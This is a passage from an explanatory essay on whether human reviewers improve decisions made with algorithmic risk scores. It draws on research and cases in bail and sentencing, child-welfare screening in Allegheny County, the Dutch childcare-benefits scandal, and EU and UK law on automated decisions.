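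Requiring judges to give reasons independent of the risk score doesn't help much, because a judge who followed the score blindly could write the same explanation as one who never looked at it. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so a defendant with a high score will usually have a record that the judge can cite separately. The same arrests then count twice, once in the record and once in the score, and look like two pieces of evidence that agree.

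A judge could also leave the score out of the record. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the record had contained no reference to COMPAS. A judge who says she used the score therefore risks a challenge that she could have avoided by not mentioning it.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could obey the rule even if they tried. He told ProPublica, in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that a high score will make the minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result in *Loomis*, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. By her account, the justices themselves had not understood COMPAS; they repeatedly asked both sides how it worked, got few answers, and had turned down a brief from Northpointe. The discussion she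 wanted would expose a judge who knows nothing about the tool, but it would not reveal how much the score affected the decision of a judge who knows a lot.

"Determinative" has a testable meaning, which is that the decision would have been different without the score. A single case can't settle this because the judge can't decide it again without having seen the score. Over many cases, though, a court could show judges the score in a random half and compare the decisions, as Dane County has done for bail. If the decisions differ between the two halves, the score determined some of them, even though nobody can tell which.

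### The case that formulas predict better

Some researchers think courts give risk scores too little weight. Their argument starts with the many studies comparing formulas with experts, of which Sarbin's study of freshmen was an early example. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the comparisons.

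Bail is harder to study than freshman grades because a defendant in jail cannot miss court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the outcome, or "label", exists only for defendants selected for release.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem that no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They used New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Judges there get cases more or less at random, and some release far more people than others. The researchers trained a program to predict who would miss court, then had it choose additional people to jail from among those whom lenient judges had released, until the total share jailed matched a stricter judge's. Because these people had all gone free, the researchers knew how each had behaved and could check whether the program had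 chosen better than the strict judges did.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports simulations in which a program that predicted defendants' risk made bail decisions better than judges had. The program reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, the only risk that New York law then let judges consider at bail. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, for whom the program predicted a 62.6% chance of misconduct. No court let the program decide any cases, and nobody observed how judges would respond to its advice.

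In later work on New York, the economist Ashesh Rambachan is more cautious about how many judges are at fault. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from a defendant's characteristics, as Courthouse News reported. The remaining judges may also make such mistakes, but his method can't show whether they do.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using data on judges who received an algorithm's recommendations and could depart from them. They estimated how much misconduct each judge's overrides led to, compared with following the algorithm at the same overall release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did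 better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. The hospital record in the opening section is an example of such information, though few judges seem to have used it well.

### What happens when judges get a score

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases and found that judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Judges gradually returned to their old habits. Supporters had hoped that better predictions would let courts release more people safely, but missed court dates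 and pretrial crime rose slightly. Alex Albright (2019), also studying Kentucky, found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants.

A similar drift occurred more recently in a large Texas county. The county introduced a risk assessment policy overnight, so researchers can compare cases from just before and just after. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

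The places supporters often cite, where jail populations fell after a risk tool was introduced, have usually changed several things at once. The reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, which the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) assesses favourably, ranged from treatment programmes that replace jail to a risk assessment for judges. Liu and colleagues argue that, in general, it is difficult to separate a tool's effect from that of the reform movement around it.

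### The Dane County trial

The trial in Dane County avoids that problem. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the PSA in a random half of first hearings. A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and a case's number determined whether the commissioner received the PSA. Nobody else knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. The researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

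*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no PSA, and 45% when she had one. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. So for at least 13 in every 100 of these defendants, the score was determinative in the sense described above, because without it they could have signed a bond instead of having to find cash. None of them could prove this. The *Loomis* rule covers sentencing and not bail, but an offender who suspected that a score had changed his sentence would have the same difficulty proving it.

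The PSA did not significantly change any of the outcomes the county cared about. The rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There were also no significant differences in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before the case ended or the measures of racial fairness. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* repeats the researchers' findings that the tool "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements" and that it did no harm.

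Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA doesn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advise that county to limit its use of the same scores when it decides what services to offer.

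The second explanation gives less reason to hope that a better tool will solve the problem. Danser and colleagues estimate that for about 95% of the people arrested, the form of bail the commissioner chooses makes no difference to whether they come to court and stay out of trouble. If that is right, even a perfect prediction would rarely have helped her prevent a missed court date or further trouble by imposing cash bail.

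### Were the decisions any more accurate?

Outcomes might stay the same even if commissioners got better at telling who needed bail. To measure accuracy, researchers have to count two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaves, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved without it. Researchers cannot observe the second kind, which is the selective labels problem again.

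Randomization makes it possible to compare the total number of errors without knowing how many people in either half of the trial received needless cash bail. Because chance decided who was in each half, the share of people who would behave if released on a signature is the same in both, apart from luck. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people. Without the score, commissioners release 700 on a signature, of whom 560 behave and 140 don't. With the score, they release 680, of whom 550 behave and 130 don't. Ten fewer well-behaved people are released with the score, so ten more must have received needless cash bail. There are also ten fewer bad releases, so the total number of errors is the same.

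*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Showing commissioners the PSA didn't significantly change how often they were wrong. They agreed with its recommendation in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 75.5% when they could. Most apparent overrides were therefore disagreements that would have occurred even if commissioners hadn't seen the recommendation.

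The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for its performance, but the range was narrow enough to show that following every PSA recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model that Meta has since replaced, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant. A newer model might do better, though it would still have only the information on the form.

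Which system is preferable depends partly on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the commissioners did better than the PSA alone if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from one hundredth to one hundred, and the evidence didn't favour the PSA alone at any of them.

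This analysis used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. In the journal version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also have to assume that seeing the score in one hearing didn't affect decisions in the next. A commissioner who sees the PSA in every other case might well start assessing all cases the way it does, which would make decisions with and without the score look more alike than they should. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such choices of trial design can alter a score's measured effect on decisions. Still, the final results on crime and missed court dates, which cover the whole trial, show no sign of a hidden benefit.

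### The arithmetic of overriding

A reviewer who corrects many of a tool's errors can still make the results worse if she also reverses some of its correct outputs. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 40% of its 100 errors, which adds 40 correct decisions, but reverses 5% of its 900 correct outputs, which loses 45. That leaves 895 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

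She breaks even when her losses equal her gains. If r is the share of correct outputs that she reverses, this happens when 900 × r = 40, so r is about 4.4%. More generally, for a tool with accuracy a and a reviewer who corrects a share c of its errors:

break-even reversal rate = c × (1 − a) / a

Suppose a judge corrects 40% of a tool's errors. If the tool is right 70% of the time, she can wrongly reverse up to 17% of its correct outputs before her decisions become less accurate than the tool's. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is only 0.4%, because the tool makes few errors for her to correct and many correct outputs that she might reverse.

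When only two decisions are possible, each override either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. This reviewer made 85 and got 40 right, or 47%. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the *Loomis* court quotes this as reassurance. But the figure doesn't show whether the staff are right in more than half of those cases.

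The calculation treats all errors as equal. But the 40 corrections might each have spared someone a needless stay in jail, and the 45 new errors might all have been missed court dates. In that case, if a needless stay is twice as bad as a missed date, the reviewer did much more good than harm. Whether she helped then depends on the ratio of harms used to set the judge's threshold.

Courts can evaluate a judge's leniency from a log of overrides alone, but not her severity. In the part of the Dane County data where commissioners saw the recommendation, they departed from it in 232 of 948 cases. In 162 of these, they granted a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, and anyone can check later how those defendants behaved. In the other 70, they imposed cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody can say how those defendants would have behaved on a signature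 bond.

Evidence from other fields suggests that people who review an AI system's output often do worse than the system would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

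The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems are old, and most participants were not experienced judges. The comparison with the better of the two is also demanding, because a court buying a tool doesn't know in advance which will be better. Newer systems may not help the reviewer, though. If they are more accurate, she has fewer errors to catch and her break-even point falls. In Dane County, the commissioners were apparently better than the PSA, but seeing it didn't improve their decisions, so the county fits the pattern only in part.

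### Should scores bind judges?

If most overrides are no better than chance, a court could allow fewer of them. It could make judges follow the recommendation unless they give a written reason, or require a second official to approve each departure. It could also reserve free discretion for the minority of judges who have shown they use it well. Kentucky's experience suggests that a mild default will lose its effect unless somebody enforces it. Binding rules also have an advantage over the approach in *Loomis*, regardless of accuracy. Anyone, including the defendant, can read a published table of scores and consequences, but nobody can inspect how much weight a judge privately gave a score.

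Zottola and colleagues recommend that Pennington County clarify its procedures for overrides and monitor how they affect decisions. These steps are modest and hard to object to, and any court that uses a risk score could take them.

The stronger version faces the selective labels problem. Suppose judges release a few defendants with high scores because of reassuring details, such as a new job or a sister who will drive them to court, and jail the rest. The released defendants will do better than the jailed ones would have. A program that learns from the released defendants will underestimate the danger of releasing everyone with those scores. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by relying on lenient judges, who release many kinds of people. They couldn't remove it, because nobody knows how the defendants jailed by even the most lenient judge would have behaved.

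Judges also pursue aims that the score omits. Wisconsin's court lists four purposes of a sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution, and keeping the offender away from the public. A forecast of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves. At a bail hearing, a judge may release a woman with a 40% chance of missing court because she is the only carer for two small children. If she then misses her date, researchers will count the release as a mistake, but the judge may have predicted the risk accurately and decided it was worth taking. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some other aims and found that their program could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. They could only test aims that can be measured with court data, which probably don't record whether a defendant has children to care for.

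This reply defends a judge who can say what aim she was pursuing, but it is a weak defense of the many judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study whose overrides looked random. A coherent aim should produce some pattern in the overrides, even if it isn't the one the algorithm was built to find.

The case for binding judges has to be made for each tool and each court, preferably with a trial like Dane County's. It would have failed in Dane County, where commissioners without the PSA imposed cash bail in about 25% of first arrests, while the PSA's recommendation was cash bail in about 36%. A binding rule would have required roughly 11 more people in every 100 to post bail before release, many of whom would have returned to court anyway. The commissioner would still have signed each order, but the local officials who filled in the table of recommendations would have been the people to ask about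 it.

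## Child-welfare and benefit decisions in public agencies

Most of the judges in the bail studies did worse than the software when they overrode it. The best evidence that staff can catch a tool's errors comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A software fault sometimes caused the hotline's screens to show the wrong risk score, and staff often acted as if they had seen the right one. Human review failed badly in the Netherlands, where officials checked childcare-benefit applications that a risk model had flagged, and the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

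### From a phone call to an investigator

When someone phones the Allegheny County hotline about a child, a call worker takes the details, looks up the family's records and makes a recommendation. The worker's supervisor then decides whether to send an investigator, which the county calls screening the case in. State law requires an investigation for some reports, including those of physical and sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate most others, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says that staff had this choice for 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, and that a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes.

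Since August 2016, staff have also had to generate a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before they decide. The tool searches the county's databases for everyone named in the report and uses earlier child-welfare reports and records from jails, juvenile probation and mental-health services. The first version also used welfare benefits. The tool doesn't use race, but the county acknowledges that some inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with race.

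The score ranks children from 1 to 20 by predicted risk. Each step covers 5% of the cases used to build the tool, so a child with a score of 20 is in the top 5%. If a report involves several children, staff see only the highest score.

Both versions of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predict events that follow a report, not abuse itself, which nobody can measure reliably. The first version made two predictions: whether a court would place the child outside her home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report her again within two years if it didn't. The second version, in use since late 2018, predicts only placement. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that repeated reports may only reflect a custody fight between separated parents. Black children were also especially overrepresented in reports.

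The authorities decide whether to place a child, so a tool that predicts placement may partly be predicting their own habits. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore compared the scores with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in the high-risk category as for other children. The link was weaker for black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89).

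The case for the tool is that staff already had these records and used them poorly. Before 2016, they investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1% led to a placement. They also screened out a quarter of the children the model would have screened in. Nine in ten of the children it scored as highest risk were reported again if nobody investigated.

In the first version, a placement score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still screen the case out if a supervisor approved. The county set this threshold to catch as many as possible of the children at risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries. In the second version, the default is to investigate if the score is above 17 and one of the children is younger than 16. (The county's documents are inconsistent about whether 16-year-olds count.) A supervisor who overrides this default must justify the decision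 in writing. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the default is not to investigate. The other 72% of reports have no default.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

In the tool's first version, some database queries returned zero instead of the correct value, such as the number of earlier reports about a family. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on screen with the scores the tool should have produced, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

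If call workers followed the score blindly, they would send the same share of families with the same displayed score for investigation, whether or not that score was right. But when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Investigators can't see the score, so their decisions are a useful check on the call workers' judgement, although both rely on some of the same records.

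Staff did equally well with the most serious errors. They investigated families who should have been labeled "mandatory" at about the same rate regardless of what the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at catching false alarms. They investigated 57% of the families whom the software had labeled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with that label on the screen, so they noticed something in some of the mistaken cases. Some of the investigations of wrongly flagged families would have happened anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of all the reports in the study.

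Staff may have ignored the scores, which would produce much the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly rule this out by showing that, among families whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The tool therefore did influence decisions, but perhaps mostly through extreme scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it.

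Because a score between 11 and 15 is in the middle of the range, staff in Allegheny may have protected some of those children by ignoring the score rather than suspecting it was wrong. The child benefits either way, but an agency that relies on its staff to catch errors should want to know which happened, because staff who ignore the scores will also ignore correct ones.

"Wrong" scores in this study were also only those miscalculated because the program had misread a record, and staff could open the same record and read it correctly. Nobody tested whether staff could spot a family for whom a correctly calculated score was misleading, which is much harder. Staff also do not seem to have discovered the fault itself, though nearly three-quarters of the call workers in a survey said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate.

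The county thought staff overrode the tool too often. While the first version was in use, staff investigated only 61% of the "mandatory" cases, and in 2019 the county was considering stronger defaults. Many of the children in the cases staff didn't investigate were older, with long histories in the system and a current allegation that didn't seem like abuse to them. The hospital data suggested that these children were at higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The county and its staff may both have been right, because a teenager can be in real danger that a child-abuse investigator can't help with. The county itself suggested directing such teenagers to other services.

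### Did the tool or the workers reduce racial gaps?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the software had decided alone. The county then sent them better data, and they reran the analysis as Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. These are the corrected shares of children screened in:

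| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Relying on the software alone would have led to investigations of more families of both races, which can by itself widen the percentage-point gap between them. But the ratio between their investigation rates would also have been larger, at 1.36 compared with 1.16 when staff used the tool.

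The paper's title is fair if the staff are compared with the software alone, but their results were roughly the same as the county's earlier ones. Part of the difference between staff and software may come from how staff read old records. GroupLens (2022), in a blog post about the study, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That judgment may be humane and even correct, but this kind of personal weighting tends to make human predictions worse than a formula's.

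Rittenhouse (2026) compares decisions with and without the tool and finds that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening and in how often children were removed from home. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Cheng and colleagues, because people using a tool can have a smaller gap than either people or the tool alone. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that an earlier version of Rittenhouse's study put the reduction at 46% of the gap in investigations. A Stanford team commissioned by the county estimated 32%, a result the county doesn't mark as statistically significant. The Stanford comparison is also hard to interpret because the county changed other policies and the later period includes the first year of the pandemic. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, provides some support,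 as access to a tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the software alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the software and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate. It is therefore unknown whether the overrides in Allegheny passed the break-even point described for judges.

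The tool still seems to be in use, since the county's undated page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense. The page also says staff can respond to a report by offering services. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a Substack article hostile to such tools, says a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into a "Pittsburgh-area tool", presumably this one, has been open since 2022 without public findings.

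### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model the authority used to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. High-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. An inaccurate application is not necessarily fraudulent, since a parent can honestly misjudge next year's working hours.

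The model kept learning during use, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reported Amnesty's conclusion that this input gave people without Dutch citizenship higher scores. A model that learns during use can also reinforce a bias. If officials check more foreign parents, they will find more of those parents' mistakes, and a model that learns from the results will select still more foreign parents for checks.

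The officials could see which parents the model had flagged, but according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), they received no information about the reasons for a high score. The EDPS describes a better arrangement, in which a welfare system passes a case to a human because of a specific problem, such as income records that conflict with what the applicant declared. An official can investigate that conflict, whereas if she has only a score, she can only go through the whole file until she finds something.

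In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and the next year it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros over its handling of nationality data. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published "Unprecedented Injustice", a report mainly about enforcement. The inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month after the report was published.

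### Separating the model from the recovery rules

Much of the financial ruin came from a rule that had nothing to do with software. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

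Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the allowance covers 90% of it. A mother should pay the remaining €1,000 herself but can prove only €800 of it. A proportionate rule would count €9,800 of costs and reclaim €180. The all-or-nothing rule reclaims the full €9,000 allowance, 50 times as much.

The average loss per applicant is the product of three things:

average loss = chance of a check × chance that the check finds a fault × amount reclaimed

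A discriminatory model makes some people more likely to be checked, while the all-or-nothing recovery rule increases the amount reclaimed from everyone found at fault. Suppose officials check 2% of Dutch citizens and 4% of other applicants, and half the checks find a small fault like the one above. The average loss per person under the proportionate rule is €1.80 for citizens and €3.60 for the others. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it is €90 and €180. The model doubles the average loss for non-citizens under either rule, but the difference between the groups is €1.80 under the proportionate rule and €90 under the all-or-nothing rule.

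The two effects multiply, so the damage can't sensibly be divided into a percentage caused by the model and a percentage caused by the rule. A harsh authority that picked parents at random would still have ruined people over missing receipts, though not disproportionately foreigners. If the rule had been proportionate, the model would still have been unlawful and officials would still have gone through people's papers because of their nationality, but few people would have lost their homes.

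Amnesty International's publications differ in how much they emphasize the model. Its press release says that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result" of the model's design. *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), its Dutch question-and-answer sheet, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The second description is more accurate, partly because anti-fraud teams also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, without needing a score for each parent.

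Dutch agencies are still arguing about such methods. NL Times reported in May 2026 that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### What the Allegheny staff had

Neither the Dutch officials nor the staff in Allegheny were told the reasons for their model's output, so the lack of reasons does not by itself account for the contrast. The Allegheny tool shows a score without reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, or might have discouraged them from looking at the original records. In the Netherlands, an explanation might not have helped an official judge a particular file, but "not a Dutch citizen" on the screen would have shown her that the model was discriminating.

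Besides the score, the staff in Allegheny had the phone call, the original records and usually at least half an hour to consider them. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later will do as well.

They could also act on what they found. A supervisor who thought a "mandatory" case was harmless could close it by writing down a reason. If she investigated needlessly, other people, including a judge who heard from the parents' lawyer, still had to agree before the family lost a child. A Dutch official could see that a mother's €200 shortfall was a small mistake, but had no lenient option under the rule as the authority read it.

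A reviewer who has only the score must treat right and wrong scores alike, so she needs other evidence to catch an error. The comparison can't show whether independent evidence and real authority are enough to make human review work, because the agencies also differed in their laws, their aims and the kind of error involved. All the staff in Allegheny had access to the records, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't compare them with staff who didn't.

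A lapse in late 2017 suggests that access alone isn't enough. Hotline staff were shorthanded and had too many calls to handle, so they began sorting reports into piles by how serious the allegations sounded, before anyone had done the full review or run the score. A week or two later, some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores, which the county admits it was lucky to notice.

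The Dutch scandal produced a lot of evidence about reviews that failed but very little about any that worked, because parents whom an official checked and cleared had much less to complain about. For evidence comparable to the Allegheny study's, researchers would need to know how officials treated both the applications that the model scored correctly and those it scored incorrectly.

Staff in Allegheny decide about every discretionary report, including those with low scores, and their best results came from families whose scores were too low. A Dutch official who saw only the applications the model had selected couldn't catch that kind of error, or notice that Dutch citizens with the same mistakes in their paperwork were passing unchecked. Even if she cleared every innocent parent whose application she reviewed, foreign parents would still have faced more checks. An agency could give officials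 a chance to see these problems by mixing in randomly chosen applications without telling them which ones they were.

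## Credit scores and the legal tests for human involvement

A loan officer often knows even less about a credit score than the Dutch officials knew about their risk model. The score may come from a separate company that keeps its formula secret, so the bank decides on the loan without understanding the score. Suppose an officer sees only each applicant's score and follows it in 99% of cases. In Europe and California, some of an applicant's strongest rights apply only when a decision is entirely or almost entirely automated, so those rights depend on whether the officer counts as a human decision-maker.

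### Who refused the loan?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

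The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges were interpreting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges thought the word was broad enough to cover calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low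 score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

Prediction is the first of the four steps that end in execution, but it can be a decision in law if the lender nearly always acts on it. A loan officer's later signature doesn't change this, because the automated step is already over.

The judges were particularly concerned that people could be left without an explanation. Under the GDPR, anyone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever made it. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have provided it because lenders generally don't have it.

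SCHUFA's appeal to trade secrets was a separate obstacle. The same court addressed such claims in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who had failed a credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that a company must give the person affected an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

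The SCHUFA ruling is awkward in that whether the agency has made a decision depends mainly on how lenders behave, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another studies the whole application, the same calculation is a decision for the first bank's customers but not for the second's. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the EU judges took the description of banks' behaviour from the German court. An agency could try to avoid the ruling by having banks promise in their contracts not to rely heavily on the score, and a court would then have to find out whether they kept the promise.

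OQ got neither her loan nor a finding that her score was wrong. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. It had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### The exceptions, and an attempt to widen them

An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

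In all other situations, Article 22 works as a ban. The Court of Justice of the EU called it a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. This is stricter than the 1995 directive, which a country could comply with by letting people object.

The contract exception is the most useful one for lenders, but its limits are unclear. A bank can argue that it couldn't offer cheap loans online within minutes unless software made the decision. An applicant can reply that a person could have assessed her, so automation was convenient but not necessary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling this dispute largely in the bank's favour in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The exception would have applied even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour,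 criticised the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

National governments seem unconvinced by the proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to their delegations in February. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the changes. That draft is only a negotiating position, and Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

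### What counts as a real reviewer

Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation may be tempted to add a person to the process and declare that the article no longer applies. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

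Dutch judges applied a similar standard to ride-hailing companies in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it dismissed anyone, and a lower court had accepted that this made the decisions human. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, concluding that the human role Uber described was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't shown how qualified or well informed these employees were, and they hadn't spoken to the drivers. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers.

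These rulings put the burden of proof on the company, which seems right because a dismissed driver can't know what happened in the risk team's office. The rulings also suggest that a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers merely look at the same alert.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

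The bigger change in the UK is that decisions made without meaningful human involvement are now generally lawful, provided that the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The older, stricter rules now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

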